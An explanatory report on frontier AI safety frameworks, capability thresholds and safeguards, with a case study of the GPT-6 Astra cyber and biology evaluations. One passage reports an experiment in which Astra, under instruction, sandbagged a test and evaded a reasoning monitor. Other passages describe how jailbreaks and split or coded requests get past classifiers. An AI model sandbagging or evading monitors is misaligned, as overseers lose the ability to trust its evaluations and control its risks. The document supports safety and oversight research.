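# Safeguards on dangerous AI capabilities at release, and when release should wait for them

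## What it means to make release depend on safeguards

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build, have some abilities that people could use to do serious damage. A model that teaches virology well may also be able to help someone develop a biological weapon, and a model that repairs software can also find flaws for an attacker to exploit. Developers release such models with safeguards, which are limits on how people can use the dangerous abilities. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, using a second model to screen the conversation, and checking who the user is.

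Most large developers have also published a policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, though each company uses its own title for them. Many of these frameworks contain a release gate, a rule that the company will not deploy a model until its safeguards meet stated conditions.

### Critical capabilities

A critical capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if nothing limited its use. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024), the company's analysts look for these capabilities by taking a field such as biosecurity, identifying the main paths by which a model could cause harm there, and working out the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. The analysts also count abilities that a user could foreseeably add by fine-tuning the model (training it further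 on a smaller set of data) or connecting it to tools. A model can therefore count as dangerous even if it does little harm without those additions.

A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The reasoning behind such thresholds is that would-be attackers' lack of knowledge protects the public. Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that many known biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because they do not know which agents would do the most harm or how to acquire them, and that a model could fill in these gaps.

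The threshold depends on how much difference the model makes. OpenAI's equivalent, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces beside those of other companies, is based on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that only repeated a textbook would not cross it. The fixed date matters because a developer that compared each model only with the previous year's would nearly always find a small increase, even if the increases added up to a large one.

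In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the upper of OpenAI's two thresholds if, without human guidance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met this threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later, on 3 September 2026, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

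OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical, but an ability at either level is a critical capability in the general sense. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical means it could open unprecedented ones. Companies also revise their thresholds. The cyber definition in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", a much harder condition to meet than "many" well-defended systems.

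The usual approach is to keep a dangerous ability in the model and control its use, because the same ability often does a lot of good. For example, finding an unknown flaw in a system is the first step in both attacking and repairing it. Google DeepMind warned in 2024 that critical capabilities may lie close to beneficial ones, and that developers may struggle to tell misuse from legitimate use.

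### Guarding the weights and guarding the use

Frontier safety frameworks sort protective measures into two groups. Security mitigations keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that is, in effect, the model. Deployment mitigations limit the use of a critical capability by people who reach the model through an app or a programming interface.

Google DeepMind rated security and deployment safeguards on separate scales. The security scale ran from level 0, ordinary industry practice, to level 4, at which almost nobody can access the model's weights. The deployment scale ran from level 0, general safety training and filters, to level 3, at which the developer can be highly confident that nobody can draw out the dangerous capability. The company had no set method for reaching deployment level 3 and called the technical options an open research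 problem.

The 2024 framework also set different deadlines for the two. Security had to be in place by the time a model reached a critical capability, and deployment mitigations by the time the company released it. This makes sense because a thief can steal a model before release, while ordinary customers can misuse it only afterward. A rule that requires safeguards only at release therefore misses earlier risks such as theft. OpenAI covers some of these by requiring safeguards during development for any model at its Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

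Deployment mitigations can limit access to a capability or its expression. Limiting access means controlling who can use the capability. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme named Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend systems. Limiting expression means controlling whether the model shows the capability in its answers and actions, whoever is asking. Developers can do this by training the model to refuse harmful requests. They can also use a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels text or internal activity as harmful or harmless and can trigger a block.

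In practice developers combine the two. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers so that they can do legitimate work the classifiers would otherwise block, an arrangement known as trusted access. OpenAI also tightens the limits for accounts it assesses as higher risk, by having Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from them. The limits on expression therefore depend on the identity check, and a mistake in the check can loosen them for the wrong person.

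### Why a hosted model is easier to guard than a downloaded one

Most people use frontier models as a hosted service. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send requests to those servers and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore intervene in any exchange.

Anthropic's plans from October 2024 described four layers of safeguards. Access controls adjust the safeguards to the customer. Classifiers check the request and the answer in real time, updating their score as the model produces each piece of text, so they can interrupt a harmful answer partway through. Slower monitors examine the text more thoroughly afterwards. The last layer looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was meant to refuse, and patches the defences against them. The developer can also close an account, or retrain a classifier overnight without changing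 the model.

All of this happens on the developer's side of the connection. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines, and their requests never reach the developer. The developer can ship a classifier with the weights, but users can switch it off. The model keeps what it learned in training, chiefly its tendency to refuse, but further training can weaken or remove that tendency. Google DeepMind warned in 2024 that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". Theft of the weights has the same result, which is why the two groups of mitigations depend on each other.

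Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. If testers discover a serious jailbreak a month after launch, the developer of a hosted model can patch it for every user at once, but downloaded copies stay as they are. The decision to release a downloadable model is therefore nearly final, and evidence that might be good enough for a hosted launch may not be good enough for a downloadable one.

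Hosted safeguards can still fail. Anthropic writes that it "cannot make guarantees" even about its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse when attackers keep adapting. Hosting gives a developer the chance to notice a failure and respond, but it doesn't ensure that the developer will do either well.

### Where the release gate came from

The idea in its present form dates from 2023, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers make if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or stop. The appeal is that two people who disagree about whether models will be able to help build weapons in one year or in ten can still agree on what a company should do when that happens.

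Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy defined a series of capability levels, each with a matching set of protections that Anthropic named AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

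OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published on 18 December 2023, set a different condition for release. Evaluators were to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, once before mitigations and once after. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. Better safeguards could therefore lower a dangerous model's score enough for OpenAI to release it. The reliability of this rule depended on the second rating, and so on how hard the evaluators tried to get past the safeguards.

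Google DeepMind's framework of 17 May 2024 contains perhaps the plainest statement of the idea. The company planned to test its models at intervals, using early warning evaluations that would trigger an alert some distance before a model reached a critical capability. If a model triggered the alert before the right mitigations were ready, the company wrote, "we would put on hold further deployment or development", or it would add other protocols, such as more precise evaluations, to ensure that no model with a critical capability was released without appropriate deployment mitigations.

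The "or else" let the company respond to an alarm by measuring more carefully instead of stopping. That is reasonable if the first alarm was crude, but less so if the second measurement becomes a way to keep going. Either way, release depended on the same condition. The second rung of the deployment ladder described how a developer might show it had met that condition. The company would set a target for robustness, meaning how well the safeguards hold against determined and adapting attackers. It would base the target on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular deployment. A red team would test the safeguards by trying to defeat them, and the company would deploy only once the safeguards had met the target. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025.

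In the same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish policies of this type, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. All twelve included deployment mitigations, but only nine stated conditions under which the company would halt deployment. The policies from Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not.

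The conditions for release have also changed since 2024. Anthropic, for example, has dropped its commitment to apply the full set of protections regardless of what its competitors do. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### The frameworks in force and the order of the work

The table gives the newest version each of the three companies had published as of early December 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) revises a text from September 2025. It adds another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in an update to its announcement of version 3.0.

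| Company | Framework | Version and date | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Described in words for each type of threat |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 (under revision) | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels and Tracked Capability Levels |

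OpenAI's entry is the least settled. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor since. In a companion document from May on how its practices line up with new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a table like this one goes out of date quickly.

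In every version, a developer that makes release depend on safeguards has to follow roughly the same steps in the same order. It first has to recognise that a model has a critical capability, or may soon have one, early enough to act. Then it builds safeguards against the ways people could misuse that capability and decides who may use it in full. Testers try to break those safeguards, looking above all for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. The developer then uses the results to argue that the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is acceptable, or admits that it is not. It has to do all this before it can sensibly decide whether to release the model, restrict it or wait.

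A developer has to maintain a model's safeguards for as long as the model is available. After release, the developer will make new models from it, such as later checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained on its outputs, and a safeguard that worked on the original may not work on them. Attackers will also keep trying to get past the safeguards, and a new jailbreak can reopen the question of whether the model should stay available.

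## Recognising that a model needs stronger safeguards

Strong safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, so developers reserve them for models that have reached a capability threshold. A threshold describes what people could do with a model, such as making a known biological weapon without expert training. Developers cannot safely test this directly, so they run substitute tests, ask experts what the results mean, and then judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

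### How the companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each set two biological thresholds, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single critical level, which depends on how much extra harm the company would expect.

| Company | Biological thresholds | Cyber thresholds |
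|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
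| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Higher: replaces the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones | None in this policy |
| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

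The companies also use different baselines, and a later baseline makes a threshold harder to reach. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed more investigation. Anthropic now covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's law and which has its own capability tiers.

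Most of this wording leaves a lot to interpretation. OpenAI at least defines severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that earlier versions of Google's framework left out the details of the analysis behind its levels.

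A threshold can be more exact. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), offered as an illustration and not a recommendation, sets a cyber threshold at solving half of the offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Outsiders could check a number like that, but a model might pass it on practice challenges and still fail against a real, defended network. Most developers have avoided relying on such numbers, although METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on them. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, which makes it hard for outsiders to say that the company decided wrongly.

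### Google's early warnings

Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and checks whether later versions have changed enough to need another assessment. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers.

The assessment relies on early warning evaluations, which test the model on the routes to harm that Google has identified. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that real users would probably add. The results show roughly how far the model is from a critical level.

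Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. The gap between the threshold and the critical level therefore has to be at least as large as the progress Google expects between full assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold. The threshold need not be a test score, since Google can also draw on expert assessments.

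When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level and what risk it poses, with outside experts if needed. They then write a response plan, which in most cases means applying safeguards. If they decide the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. The framework sets no fixed limit on how far the threshold can move, and the decision is made by Google, which wants to release the model.

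In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its critical levels and cover harm that would be significant but not severe. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the tracked level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack with these weapons. Google then applies safeguards and assesses the remaining risk in proportion, without the safety case it requires at a critical level. Google has no tracked level for cyber, so a model just short of the critical cyber level does not trigger this lighter process.

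### When a company cannot rule a capability out

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model can still fail a test of an ability it has if the testers write poor instructions or give it too little time. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

The burden of proof therefore matters when testing is careless. If a company adds safeguards only once tests have proved a dangerous ability, careless testing leads to a release with weak safeguards. A rule that requires safeguards unless the company can show that the ability is absent would instead lead to safeguards the model may not need. This rule also gives the company a reason to test well, since it can avoid the extra safeguards only by producing good evidence.

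Anthropic's 2025 policy set out this rule in full. To keep its ordinary safeguards on a model that called for comprehensive testing, the company had to do four things:

- identify the most likely and most serious routes to harm;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from versions without safety training;
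- forecast whether more training or better techniques would raise the scores before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". An early case was Claude Opus 4, which in May 2025 became the first model the company deployed with its stronger protections, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had begun preparing these protections before any of its models needed them, because it expected its next models to be closer to the threshold.

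One drawback of the rule, which Anthropic accepted, is that its models might need the stronger safeguards for a long period without being demonstrably close to a threshold, because the company couldn't rule the danger out. The rule also requires judgement, since nobody can rule out an ability completely and someone has to decide how much doubt is too much. To rule an ability out, Anthropic required that the model be unlikely to reach the threshold unless widely available techniques improved surprisingly fast.

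Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The current version still puts the burden on developers, but does so in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

Under a weaker form of the rule in OpenAI's framework, staff start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. The company was going further in cybersecurity by December 2025, when Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If models improve that quickly, a company that waits for proof may have little time left to build safeguards.

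### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI can follow these tests with deeper studies, such as expert trials or laboratory work. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone doesn't establish that the model has reached the capability threshold.

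On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI had been tightening controls for more than three weeks when it confirmed, on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level.

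Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. This was the most striking score but one of the least informative, because it reflects some mixture of skill and memory. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code and the later repair, and tries to turn each flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the result, meaning that Astra may have seen material about these old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different one and used that to take control.

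OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have memorised them. The sample is narrow, with only 20 flaws from one piece of software.

These tests still mostly start from a known flaw, whereas the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI's experts therefore ran longer trials on a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened with extra defences. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work.

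Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and within 12 hours had used one to gain higher privileges. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because some systems may still be unpatched.

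The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

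The first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's expert trials covered two products. The failures in Irregular's tests count against a finding of Critical, although those tests ran without public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave Astra web access. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". The evidence is strong that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, but weaker that it can do so across many of the best-defended systems. Even a sceptic would struggle to rule out that broader capability, which is all the cannot-rule-out rule requires.

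### Why biology is harder to judge

Testers can check whether a model's attack on a browser works by running it in an isolated environment. They can't check whether a model can help make a dangerous new virus by making the virus and seeing whether it spreads, so OpenAI uses proxies, which are harmless tasks that it thinks need some of the same skills.

For the High biological threshold, Astra passed the indicative score on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. For Critical, it used four tests of biological design:

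| What the model predicts | Cut-off | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter mammal cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria and its surroundings evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

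Astra reached none of the cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. For the last three tests, however, the company says setting a cut-off is "difficult". It chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the right figure for the human protein test were 0.40 instead of 0.60, Astra would have reached it.

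The four tests also cover only one of the bottlenecks OpenAI lists, novel design. The others include creative ideas, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. Astra did little better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the gene-therapy and coronavirus tests, which gives OpenAI's conclusion some support. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found larger gains elsewhere. A version of Astra trained not to refuse reproduced published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

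OpenAI seems to have placed the burden of proof differently in the two fields. In cybersecurity, it acted because it could not rule out Critical. In biology, it left Astra at High because its scores were below provisional cut-offs, although this evidence falls well short of ruling out Critical.

### How the tests mislead

As models improve, they can saturate a test, scoring so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes a slightly better model from a much better one. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag exercise that caused concern in 2025, and it thinks two of its four tests for High biological capability may be close to saturated. A company that keeps using saturated tests knows that its model is past the lower threshold but learns almost nothing about how far it is from the higher one.

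Contamination can be less obvious than a model remembering old flaws. In one protein test, OpenAI gave models five candidates without saying that only one was correct. Some early versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out the model's full ability, lowers scores. Safety training can cause it, because a model that refuses a question gets no marks for it. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge with a cut-off of 80%, Astra scored 63%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies somewhere between, and whether Astra passes depends on how refusals are counted. It is better to test a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI did for most of its Critical biology tests.

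A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

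Astra did this under instruction, so the experiment shows that it has the ability, not that it tends to use it. The result still weakens the case for trusting a low score. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or by using a cautious upper estimate based on results where the model was trying. The second option works only if testers can tell when the model was trying.

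## Building safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help

Once a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards, it has to keep the model from giving dangerous knowledge to anyone who asks. Developers do this in layers, training the model to withhold that knowledge and running other programs that check each conversation and can cut it off.

Two invented requests show what each layer does. A would-be attacker asks a model for step-by-step help to turn a known virus into a weapon. A graduate student asks why the respiratory virus in a lab experiment keeps failing to grow. The model should give the attacker nothing useful. The student's request is harder to handle, because most people who ask this are probably doing ordinary research, but a detailed answer would also help someone growing the virus to hurt people.

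### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for answering acceptable requests and declining the rest. The model learns to judge what the user seems to want, and then either helps fully or not at all. This works well when the harm is obvious but badly when the user's intent is unclear.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, demonstrated the problem with o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way. They asked it about the electrical set-up for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full, with figures, when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly blunter words. Whether the student got an answer would depend on wording in the same way. A developer who wanted more consistency would have to choose between refusing nearly all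 virology questions and giving answers that sometimes help an attacker.

### Safe completion

OpenAI's alternative, built into GPT-5 in 2025, is safe completion, in which the model helps as far as it safely can. The training focuses much more on whether the answer is safe than on guessing what the user intends. The model learns to answer harmless questions in full and to give only general guidance, without practical detail, on restricted topics. If even general guidance would be unsafe, it declines, briefly says why and suggests something else.

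As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the training has two stages. In the first, a model drafts answers with OpenAI's written safety policy in its instructions, and a second model throws out the unsafe drafts. The researchers then train the new model on the remaining drafts with the policy removed from the instructions, so that it learns to reason about the policy from memory. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises on many prompts and receives a reward for each answer. Automated graders give every answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

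*r* = *h* × *s*

Multiplying the scores means an answer has to do reasonably well on both. The table shows how this might work for the student's question, using made-up scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed troubleshooting for this virus | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Common reasons why cultures fail, without specifics | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

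The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, so a refusal that offers such help scores higher than a bare refusal. Intent still matters when a user openly states a harmful purpose, as the attacker does. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should then decline to give even general information that it would give to someone else.

To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers compared the models on 2,000 other prompts and also found them similarly safe, but more often preferred the safe-completion model's help. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests,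 although the researchers think most of the extra failures were minor.

Among the answers about biological risk that graders marked unsafe, the share with moderate or high potential for harm fell from 42.7% with o3 to 14.7% with GPT-5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the drop can't all be credited to safe completion.

OpenAI warns that a user can combine partial help from several sessions or accounts into something harmful, even if each step is permissible on its own. A model that checks one answer at a time will miss this. Other researchers keep the refusal and try to improve it. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a way to steer a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

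### Adversarial training and a stricter setting

An attacker who is refused will usually try again with a disguised request. In adversarial training, the developer generates many such requests, often with another model, and trains the target model to resist them. The model may learn to resist only the tricks it has seen, so OpenAI took half the prompts in one of its tests of Astra from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. Astra does better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of disguised cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol.

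OpenAI trained Astra to follow a second, stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for higher-risk accounts without swapping the model. In cybersecurity, this setting rules out most of the dual-use work (work with both legitimate and harmful uses) that Astra normally does. A similar setting for biology makes Astra withhold detail on a wider range of questions. If OpenAI switched it on for the student's account, the student would probably get a vaguer answer than a colleague who asked the same question.

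OpenAI tested the normal setting with biology prompts drawn from real use, red-teaming and synthetic data:

| Type of request | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe answers | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe answers | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | No needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra's largest proportional improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was on severe requests, where unsafe answers fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. In exchange, needless refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, which is fair in absolute terms. GPT-5.5 refused harmless requests much more often, at 8.3%.

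SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on and found a larger effect on harmless requests. Astra blocked or sidestepped 4.7% of those about biology, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. About one in six of those requests still got some kind of answer, though SecureBio has noted that such answers vary a lot in risk.

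### Classifiers for requests and answers

Developers expect some disguised requests to get past the model's training, so they add an input classifier to check the request and an output classifier to check the answer. If an attacker disguises a request for help with a weapon well enough that the model starts to answer, the output classifier can still stop the answer when dangerous material appears.

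Anthropic's version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), begins with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what users may and may not get help with. It allows help with high-school chemistry, for example, but not with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes sample requests and answers for every category. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the samples, add known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the result. When a new danger appears, they can revise the list and generate new training data. The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

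A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a set level. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

The best-known results from this work come from two different systems. An estimated 183 active participants attacked the first, a prototype, for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical system, which by early 2025 guarded only against chemical weapons misuse. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%, but the researchers tested it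 only with automated attacks.

The range of topics covered also affects the refusal rate. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of topics, which included biological and nuclear weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The exercise also uncovered a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Developers therefore have to test the whole system, including the code that acts on a classifier's flag.

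Separate input and output classifiers can miss attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or that get the model to answer in code words that make sense only when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. Attackers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

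### Why two tiers save compute

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so developers can save a lot of computation by giving them only a quick check. OpenAI runs a fast filter on every conversation for topics in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged text goes to a reasoning monitor, a model trained to identify what kind of threat, if any, an answer poses and to block high-risk answers. A question about a cake recipe isn't flagged, so it doesn't go to the monitor. The attacker's and the student's requests both do. The monitor is meant to block answers that help with weapons and certain detailed help with dual-use lab work. OpenAI's examples of such lab work include troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, so the monitor could block Astra's answer to the student if it gave too much detail.

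To illustrate the saving, suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day, the topic filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, and the reasoning monitor uses 100.

| Arrangement | Filter cost | Monitor cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks everything | 0 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Filter passes on 5% | 1 million | 5 million | 6 million |
| Filter passes on 50% | 1 million | 50 million | 51 million |

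The average compute per exchange is *f* + *p* × *m*, where *f* is the compute the filter uses, *m* is the compute the monitor uses, and *p* is the share of exchanges that the filter passes on. Running the filter first saves the most compute when the filter uses very little and passes on few exchanges.

Having a monitor check whatever the topic filter flags also makes the filter's mistakes less annoying. If a single classifier wrongly flags a cake recipe, the user gets a refusal. If the topic filter wrongly flags it, the monitor checks the recipe and lets it through, and the user probably never notices. The developer can therefore make the filter very sensitive, which is necessary because the monitor never checks what the filter misses. If the filter catches only 80% of harmful exchanges, the whole system can't catch more than 80%, however good the monitor is.

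Anthropic adopted the same structure, but its first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's looks for a topic. In the first version that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier was about a third the size of the second-stage one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Because the first classifier had to check everything, it accounted for about 77% of the system's total compute. To save much more, the researchers needed a filter that used almost no compute.

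### Classifiers that use the model's internal activity

They found one in the model's own calculations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token and then discards. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange is probably harmful. The estimated probability of harm is σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

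The probe adds very little computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. Anthropic had already found that a classifier reusing the model's calculations could slightly outperform a separate one that increased computation by about 25%, at least on fixed test sets.

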